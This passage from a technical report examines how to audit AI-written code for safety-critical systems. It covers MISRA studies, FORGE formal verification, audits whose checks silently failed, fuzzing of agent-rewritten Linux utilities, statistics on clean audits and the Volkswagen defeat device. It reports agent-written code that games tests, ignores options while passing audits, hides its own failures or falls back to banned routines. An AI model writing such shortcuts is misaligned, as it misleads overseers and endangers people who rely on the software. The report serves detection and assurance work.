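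That exception does not suit most LLM-written code, because a language model starts from a description in ordinary language and engineers usually have to read the resulting C to check that it is correct. The readability rules make that review easier.

A program can also obey every MISRA rule and contain a shortcut. A table of stored test answers, for example, is ordinary C.

### How LLM-written code compares with MISRA

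Four studies have measured LLM-written code against MISRA or similar rules. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five chatbots for checksum code that was "100% compliant" with MISRA C++. *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, a student report by Öztop (2026), tested six tools on two tasks in C, with three attempts at each. The Scania and AUMOVIO studies also include code written by engineers.

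| Study | Code tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Umer | Five C++ programs of 52 to 69 lines | 13 to 67 violations per program |
| Öztop, easier task | 18 C programs that calculate a checksum | Average of 0.3 to 2.3 violations, depending on the tool |
| Öztop, harder task | 18 C programs that encode data | Average of 1.0 to about 15 violations |
| Scania | Six C modules by two models | Two passed the MISRA check |
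| AUMOVIO | 822 C and C++ functions | Fewer violations than engineers' code in C, but not consistently in C++ |

The models Umer tested are now old, and the number of violations is a poor measure of how serious they are. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations, but it did not compile.

Öztop found a similar conflict between compliance and correctness. On the harder task, Claude's programs averaged one violation, but two of the three gave wrong output. ChatGPT's programs averaged 5.3 violations, but all of them worked. ChatGPT also wrote a decoder that the prompt had not requested, and the extra code created more chances for violations. In a DO-178C project, that decoder would be extraneous code unless someone added a requirement for it.

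Just over half of the violations on the harder task (68 of 132) were of one advisory rule, which says a function should have a single exit point. The models often wrote functions that return early when they detect an error, as many C programmers do.

In the Scania study, the only two programs that passed the MISRA check were gearbox controllers written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The engineers' own gearbox code failed with six violations of required rules. The researchers think this reflects Scania's approved adaptations of MISRA rather than unsafe code. For the steering module, the engineers' own code had no violations, but the existing files it included had six. Some failures attributed to the models' steering modules may therefore come from code the models did not write.

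The AUMOVIO study is the clearest reason to be cautious about these scores. Its checkers looked for simple text patterns, using rules inspired by MISRA and another automotive standard. The engineers' production code averaged 2.45 violations of the C coding rules per function, compared with 1.22 for the best language model.

Zinovyeva and colleagues do not conclude that the model wrote better C. The checkers rewarded functions that tested every pointer before using it. The engineers often left out such a test because another part of the program had already ensured that the pointer was valid, which a pattern checker cannot detect if it analyses only one function. The extra tests take up memory and make timing harder to analyse. At Level A, each would also add a decision to cover, possibly with a branch that no valid input can reach.

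The engineers' code broke the C++ coding rules least often, with 0.84 violations per function compared with 1.25 for the best model. Only one of the nine developers in the trial said the assistant's code always followed the rules.

### Restricting the Java that a model may write

A coding standard can also make a program easier to verify formally. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe FORGE, a system in which a language model writes Java and other software turns that Java into mathematical models, which the engineers do not have to read.

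The process has four stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the Java from a numbered list of requirements, and records which requirement each class, method and field implements.
2. FORGE checks that the Java compiles, follows the restrictions and matches the list of requirements.
3. It extracts a state machine, which describes the controller's modes and the conditions for moving between them. From the Java and the state machine, it generates input for three verifiers.
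4. If a verifier reports a problem, FORGE turns the report into instructions for the model, which revises the Java.

FORGE requires each controller to have one main method, with an outer set of `if` statements for the modes and an inner set for the transitions. The model may not use several modern Java features, including lambdas (short unnamed functions) and the one-line form of `if`. FORGE restricts Java because its extraction software can recognise only certain patterns, whereas MISRA restricts C to avoid unsafe or unpredictable behaviour.

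The three verifiers check for different faults. Dafny checks the conditions before and after each transition. FDR4 checks for deadlocks, in which the controller cannot respond to any event, and for endless internal activity. Isabelle proves that certain properties always hold and also checks for deadlocks, using a different method.

Wei and colleagues tested FORGE on controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The systems had 23, 51 and 81 requirements. All 15 runs passed the three verifiers within two or three rounds. When the model had only one attempt and no feedback, none of 30 programs passed. In another 15 runs, the model received reports from the earlier checks but not from the verifiers, and every final program failed at least one verifier.

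The results support using verifier feedback, but they come from one model and three similar controllers. A controller also passes if it satisfies the properties that FORGE generates, which may not cover everything in the requirements.

One revision shows how feedback can change code that was not faulty. The chemical detector had a final mode in which it did nothing, which Wei and colleagues describe as harmless. Dafny and FDR4 accepted this behaviour, but Isabelle could not complete its proof because no operation covered that mode. FORGE then prompted the model to add an operation that left the controller in the same mode, and the proof passed.

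FORGE also checks for empty proofs. With its early templates, the verifier sometimes had to prove only that "true" was true. Wei and colleagues replaced those templates and added an audit that rejects such proofs.

The part of FORGE most relevant to shortcut detection is its comparison of code with requirements, which reports any requirement with no code and any public Java element with no requirement. This resembles DO-178C's search for extraneous code, but the model that writes the Java also writes the record of what each part is for, so it could assign a shortcut to a genuine requirement. The check also works on whole elements such as methods, so it would miss a fallback inside a method that has a requirement. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the check finds missing implementations but not incorrect ones.

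The FORGE paper describes FORGE's output as evidence toward an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim. It does not call the output certification, which would also require independent review, control of changes, validation of the requirements and qualification of the tools.

Tool qualification is a substantial gap because the verifiers check models extracted from the Java rather than the Java itself. If the extraction software leaves out a transition, all three verifiers could pass a model that differs from the program. Wei and colleagues have not shown that the extraction preserves the meaning of the Java, so until someone does, an engineer has to compare the models with the code before relying on the proofs.

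### Standards and guidance for AI

New standards for AI mostly concern AI that runs inside the finished product, such as a neural network that recognises a runway in camera images. The network's behaviour comes from training data, so an auditor cannot trace each part of it to a requirement as DO-178C expects. AI-written source code does not have this problem, because it is fixed text that people can trace, test and review.

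| Document | Status | AI components | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983, for aviation | In preparation, with publication planned for the end of 2026 | Covered | Not its main subject, so DO-178C still applies |
| ISO/IEC 22440, on functional safety and AI | Draft in June 2026 | Covered | Partly relevant, through an appendix on AI tools |
| Joint guidance on AI in operational technology | Published in December 2025 | Covered | Not its main subject |

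Workshop slides from June 2026 by ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, give the publication plan for ED-324/ARP6983, and Zietsman gives the same target. The standard shifts the focus from tracing code to tracing data and models, and from exact behaviour to statistical limits on performance. These changes suit a neural network in an aircraft, but they do not replace the evidence needed for conventional code that a language model wrote.

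ISO/IEC 22440 is more relevant to AI-written code. According to ELISA's slides, it includes an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which could apply to a coding assistant or a shortcut detector. The standard was still a draft, so a team could not yet treat the appendix as a settled requirement.

CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, issued the joint guidance with cybersecurity agencies in Australia and several other countries. The guidance covers AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and electrical switches. It advises operators on where to use AI in these systems, how to govern it and how to keep people in control. It does not set a certification procedure for ordinary controller software that an AI system helped to write, so an operator buying a controller with such software would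 still have to ask the supplier for evidence under IEC 61508 or the relevant industry standard.

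## What a clean audit shows about software in service

A check that has stopped running reports no problems. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes this happening on a platform that Claude agents wrote for a healthcare practice. The platform handled scheduling, payroll and note-taking, and ran its own backups and access controls. Its operator had no formal training in software engineering and could not have written it herself. Separate Claude agents reviewed the code without seeing the first agents' conversation, and the operator tried each change on a private copy of the platform before approving it.

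Over time, she and the agents added many automatic checks, often in response to a failure. Ferris and Bonilla compared these checks with 84 items from four outside sources: two lists of common web security risks, a list of dangerous software weaknesses and the US rules on protecting health data. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items (82%), though nobody had consulted the sources while building them. All four sources are public, so the models may have learned them in training.

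An item counts as covered if one of the checks addresses it, but the check may still not work. Several of the platform's checks failed in ways that made the results look better than they were:

- Some backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running and did not report a failure.
- One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result.

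Suppose 40 of 50 checks pass, 2 fail and 8 never run. If the pass rate counts only the checks that ran, it is 40 out of 42, or 95%, although only 80% of all the checks passed. If the two failing checks also stop running, the reported rate rises to 100%.

A fourth check, a monitor, disrupted the service by repeatedly trying to repair legitimate long-running work that it had misclassified as a failure.

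The operator did not trust a test just because it passed. She had the targeted failure recreated and confirmed that the test then failed. An auditor looking for shortcuts can do the same by adding a program with a known shortcut to every batch. If the audit doesn't flag that program, the auditor knows something is wrong with the audit.

The study covers one operator and one platform. Ferris and Bonilla reconstructed events afterwards from two interviews and six months of project records. The study doesn't establish that the checks reduced the number of defects or that the platform was secure.

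### Programs that met a new kind of test

A better experiment withholds one method of testing until the developers have finished. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, did this with ten Linux utilities, including the search program `grep`, the text viewer `less` and the build tool `make`. Claude Opus 4.8 agents rewrote each utility in C from its documentation, without access to the original source code or program. Other agents then audited each rewrite, first against the documentation and then for security faults, and sent it back for repair until it passed or had gone through 20 security audits.

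The auditing agents could use almost any standard tool except fuzzing, running a program on masses of generated inputs. Fuzzing would have led them to repair the faults that the final test was meant to count. Shafique and colleagues then fuzzed both the new and the original programs. One method supplied 4,280 random test cases, about 12 gigabytes in total. The other tracked which parts of the program each input reached and generated more inputs from the useful ones.

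The researchers traced every crash and hang to its cause and found 19 separate failures in the original programs and five in the AI-written ones:

| AI-written program | Failure | Cause | Did the original fail in the same way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `dc`, a calculator | Hang | Calculating an enormous power in full | Yes |
| `grep` | Hang | An existing text-matching library | Yes |
| `ptx`, an index maker | Crash | The same library | Yes |
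| `ptx` | Hang | A slow algorithm that the agents chose | No, it hung for another reason |
| `tnftp`, a file-transfer program | Crash | An existing library for editing commands | Yes |

This is good evidence that the AI-written utilities crash less often on strange inputs, but weaker evidence that they work correctly, because this kind of fuzzer detects only crashes and hangs. The original shell, `dash`, crashed on a rare combination of two features. The AI-written version avoided the crash because it doesn't support that combination and reports an error instead.

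The development record shows more clearly that audits can miss shortcuts. `less` accepted 11 command-line options and then ignored them. Four rounds of audit missed these unfinished options, which count as shortcuts here. So did a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, partly because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. Fuzzing would probably have missed them too, since ignoring an option rarely causes a crash.

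The first finished version of `make` passed all its agent-written tests and more than 20 audits, but could build little beyond a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues discovered this when they tried it on the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages. Repairs took about another week. The agents had derived both the program and its tests from the same documentation, so the two could share omissions that only an independent test would expose.

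### A setting the scanner did not work out

A scanner can also run as intended and still pass code that breaks the rule it checks for. Vanta, a company that sells compliance software, tested this with SOC 2, a set of criteria that auditors use to assess how companies protect customers' data. In *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), three Claude models each wrote code for four tasks, once from a prompt that didn't mention security and once from a prompt with a sentence naming SOC 2. A simple scanner then searched the 24 results for text patterns.

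One result set up a cloud database. The rule was that anyone who deletes the database must first save a final copy, called a snapshot. This is a simplified version of the code:

```hcl
variable "environment" {
  default = "dev"
}

locals {
  is_prod             = var.environment == "prod"
  skip_final_snapshot = !local.is_prod
}

resource "aws_db_instance" "main" {
  skip_final_snapshot = local.skip_final_snapshot
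}
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Unless someone changes the environment to `prod`, `is_prod` is false and `skip_final_snapshot` is true, so deleting the database also destroys the data. The scanner passed the file because the text `skip_final_snapshot = true` does not appear in it. A production database would be safe, and the model had documented the behaviour, but the default setting still broke the rule. An auditor can avoid this mistake by having the configuration tool calculate the final values and checking those.

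The scanner raised false alarms for similar reasons. It flagged a rule that rejected connections from any internet address, because the rule had to include the address range it was rejecting.

The study's search for dangerous code is even more relevant to a clean audit. The researchers first looked for four insecure practices, such as storing a password in the code, and confirmed none in the first 16 results. They suspected the list was incomplete, so they added five more practices. When they searched the unchanged files again, they found three serious vulnerabilities. One let an outsider run commands on the server, and the other two exposed users' files or personal data.

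The researchers rechecked every item the scanner failed, but not every item it passed. They found the snapshot problem only because they also reviewed the passes for the newest model, so they don't know how many similar mistakes remain in the earlier results. The study is also small, with one attempt per task and prompt for each model, and Vanta has a commercial interest in the subject.

### What an audit of 1,000 programs can show

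Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 programs, of which 2% contain shortcuts. The check has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. On average, it will give these results:

| | Contains a shortcut | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 18 | 10 |
| **Not flagged** | 2 | 970 |

If people read the 28 flagged programs and remove the 18 with shortcuts, two of the remaining 982 programs still contain shortcuts. The audit reduces the rate from 2% to about 0.2%.

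Now suppose the same check finds no shortcuts in 1,000 programs from another supplier. The supplier's rate may still be above zero. If a share p of its programs contain shortcuts, each program has a chance of 0.9p of containing one that the check will catch. The chance of catching none in 1,000 programs is:

(1 − 0.9p)^1000

The chance that the check catches nothing falls to 5% when the supplier's rate, p, is about 0.33%. At any higher rate, the check would have had at least a 95% chance of catching something, so 0.33% is the 95% upper bound on p. With perfect recall, the bound would be 0.30%.

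An audit with no flags should make the auditor suspicious. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the check should flag about ten of every 1,000 honest programs, and the chance that it flags none of them is about 4 in 100,000. Much more likely, the check did not run, as on the healthcare platform, or its false-alarm rate on these programs is far below 1%. A more believable clean result would include about ten flagged programs that people had read and found honest.

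The bound also assumes that the programs are independent samples of the supplier's work. If agents copied the same test set-up into 500 of them, the auditor has fewer than 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. If the supplier switches models, the old result may no longer apply.

Both calculations depend on the 90% recall. This table shows what happens if the true figure is lower:

| True recall | Caught, out of 20 shortcuts | Missed | Upper bound if the check catches none in 1,000 programs |
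|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 0.33% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 0.60% |
| 10% | 2 | 18 | 3.0% |
| 0% | 0 | 20 | No bound |

Auditors usually measure recall on shortcuts they already know about, because they need labelled examples. Suppose a check catches 90% of shortcuts of known kinds but only 10% of new kinds, and the code contains 20 shortcuts, ten of each. The check will catch nine shortcuts of known kinds and one of a new kind, so its true recall is 50%. An auditor who trusts the 90% figure will divide the ten caught by 0.9 and estimate that the code contains about 11 shortcuts, when it contains 20.

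Nothing in the results would reveal the error. The first list in the SOC 2 study had the same problem, since a search for four insecure acts cannot show whether a fifth occurred. Likewise, the HACKTRACE detector's near-perfect score applies only to the kinds of shortcut in its test set.

An auditor can look for unknown kinds of shortcuts by reading a random sample of the programs that the check did not flag. This takes a lot of work for a modest result. In the first example, the check left 972 programs unflagged. If the auditor reads 100 of them and finds no shortcuts, the other 872 could still contain more than 25 at the 95% confidence level, even if the auditor never overlooks one.

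### Very low failure rates

A program with no shortcuts can still be dangerous. The earlier `alarm` function, which stays silent at exactly the limit, and the slow algorithm in `ptx` are both honest mistakes. A ten-minute delay would be a failure in a controller that must respond within a fraction of a second. A shortcut can also go years without causing harm. For example, the fallback in `my_sort` will never run if the program only sorts short lists.

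People who approve safety-critical software need to know how often it will fail dangerously. Some equipment in civil aircraft must have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour, as Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody could run software for long enough to show, by counting failures, that it meets such a requirement.

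If software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). At one failure per billion hours, this chance falls to 5% after about three billion hours. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the general rule that it takes 3 × 10^x hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10^−x per hour. The bound for 1,000 clean programs comes from the same mathematics.

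Three billion hours is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers. Butler and Finelli's own example was stricter, allowing a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures.

Butler and Finelli also considered two ways to reduce the testing needed. In the first, developers repair each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure rate had fallen as researchers removed its bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

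The other idea is to have several teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will hardly ever fail together. But independence is also hard to demonstrate, because joint failures could be hundreds of times more common than this assumption predicts and a century of testing would probably still not reveal one. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program, they found that versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Versions written by language models may have the same problem, given how often models from different companies agreed when judging shortcuts.

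Testing is much more practical for software that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system. By Ladkin's rule, 30,000 demands without a failure are needed to show a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand. At one minute per test, this would take about three weeks. The tests must resemble the real demands, and the system must start each test in a known state.

IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates. Standards such as DO-178C therefore rely heavily on evidence from the development process, but that evidence does not establish the failure rate either. Littlewood and Strigini thought that the approach in its predecessor, DO-178B, did not inspire confidence that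 equipment met the one-in-a-billion requirement.

### Failures that the log does not record

Ladkin's rule also requires the test to detect every failure. AI-written code may make this harder. *AIRA* compared 955 public files attributed to AI with 955 written by people, looking for code that hides its own failures. One example is a function that catches the error when it fails to save data, then returns "ok". The scan found 0.435 serious problems per AI-attributed file and 0.242 per human-written file.

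These are patterns flagged by one tool, not observed failures, and the files are not from infrastructure. But if a controller contains such a function, its log could show thousands of failure-free hours during which the function saved nothing.

The conditions of use must also match the conditions of the test. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The developer had taken care to avoid any such dependency and had used no outside functions known to rely on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. No number of hours with a good signal would have revealed that dependency, and undeclared delegation can stay hidden in the same way.

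### Software that recognised its test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of evading its emissions tests. The case is a useful precedent because people wrote the software and regulators had tested the cars. In an official test, a car stands on rollers and follows a published speed profile. One US test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers about 11 miles.

Publishing an emissions test's driving profile makes the test fair and repeatable, but it also lets a programmer write code that recognises the test. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains how Volkswagen's engine software did this using measurements such as time and distance travelled. When the measurements did not match the test, the software switched off some of the emission controls. Some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

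Repeating the official test would not have exposed this. Contag and colleagues instead analysed the firmware, the software stored in the engine's control unit. They combined reverse engineering with technical documents that circulated among car enthusiasts, then wrote a program to search 926 firmware images for the same logic. It found 406 potential defeat devices, as regulators call such mechanisms.

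The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch, which made the control unit, had written the code and that Volkswagen had enabled it through settings. An auditor who reviewed only Volkswagen's contribution would have seen a list of numbers. An audit of AI-written software could miss a problem in the same way if it covers the agent's code but not the libraries and settings that code depends on.

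The search program was designed to find Volkswagen's mechanism. Contag and colleagues also found a defeat device in the Fiat 500X that used a timer instead. As in the SOC 2 study, a clean result from a search for one mechanism would be weak evidence that others are absent.

Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that testing cars on rollers is "just not enough anymore". Testers can still learn a lot by changing the test conditions. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for checking a car's emissions for suspicious changes without access to its code.

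The comparison with AI-written code is limited, because Volkswagen's software existed to deceive regulators, while most of the shortcuts in the earlier sections helped a program pass a benchmark or earn a reward. But a program can behave differently in service without detecting a test. The GPU program described earlier, for example, switches to PyTorch for large batches. To find either kind of behaviour, the auditor has to read the code or test it under conditions that its author did not expect.

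### Evidence from deployed infrastructure

The shortcuts described in the earlier sections come from benchmarks, training runs, programming competitions and development projects. None comes from AI-written code running an electricity grid, a water system or a similar service, so we cannot infer from them how common shortcuts are in such code.

If a thorough search of public records found no shortcuts in AI-written code in service, that would still be weak evidence that none exist. Suppliers of industrial controllers rarely publish their source code, so outsiders cannot inspect it. Companies may not record which lines an AI system wrote. A program that delegates its work can give correct results for years, without an incident that would prompt anyone to inspect it. These systems may also contain little AI-written code so far, so a lack of incidents may be weak evidence of how such code will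 perform when it is common.

We can treat public reporting as another check with unknown recall. Suppose 20 deployed programs contain shortcuts, and each program's shortcuts have an independent 5% chance of being reported. The chance that none are reported is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 58 such programs, it is still about 5%.

Reports of failures are often too vague to show whether a shortcut was involved. In March 2026, Futurism cited a Financial Times report that "gen-AI assisted changes" may have contributed to major outages at Amazon's online shop. Junior and mid-level engineers then had to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The account does not establish whether any of the earlier changes contained a shortcut, an honest mistake or neither.

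An operator can collect better evidence than the public can. If the operator's contract requires the supplier to keep each agent's trajectory and record which files the agent wrote, an investigator can check both after a failure. The software can also log every use of a fallback. In `my_sort`, one extra line before the call to `sorted` would record each time the banned routine ran in service.
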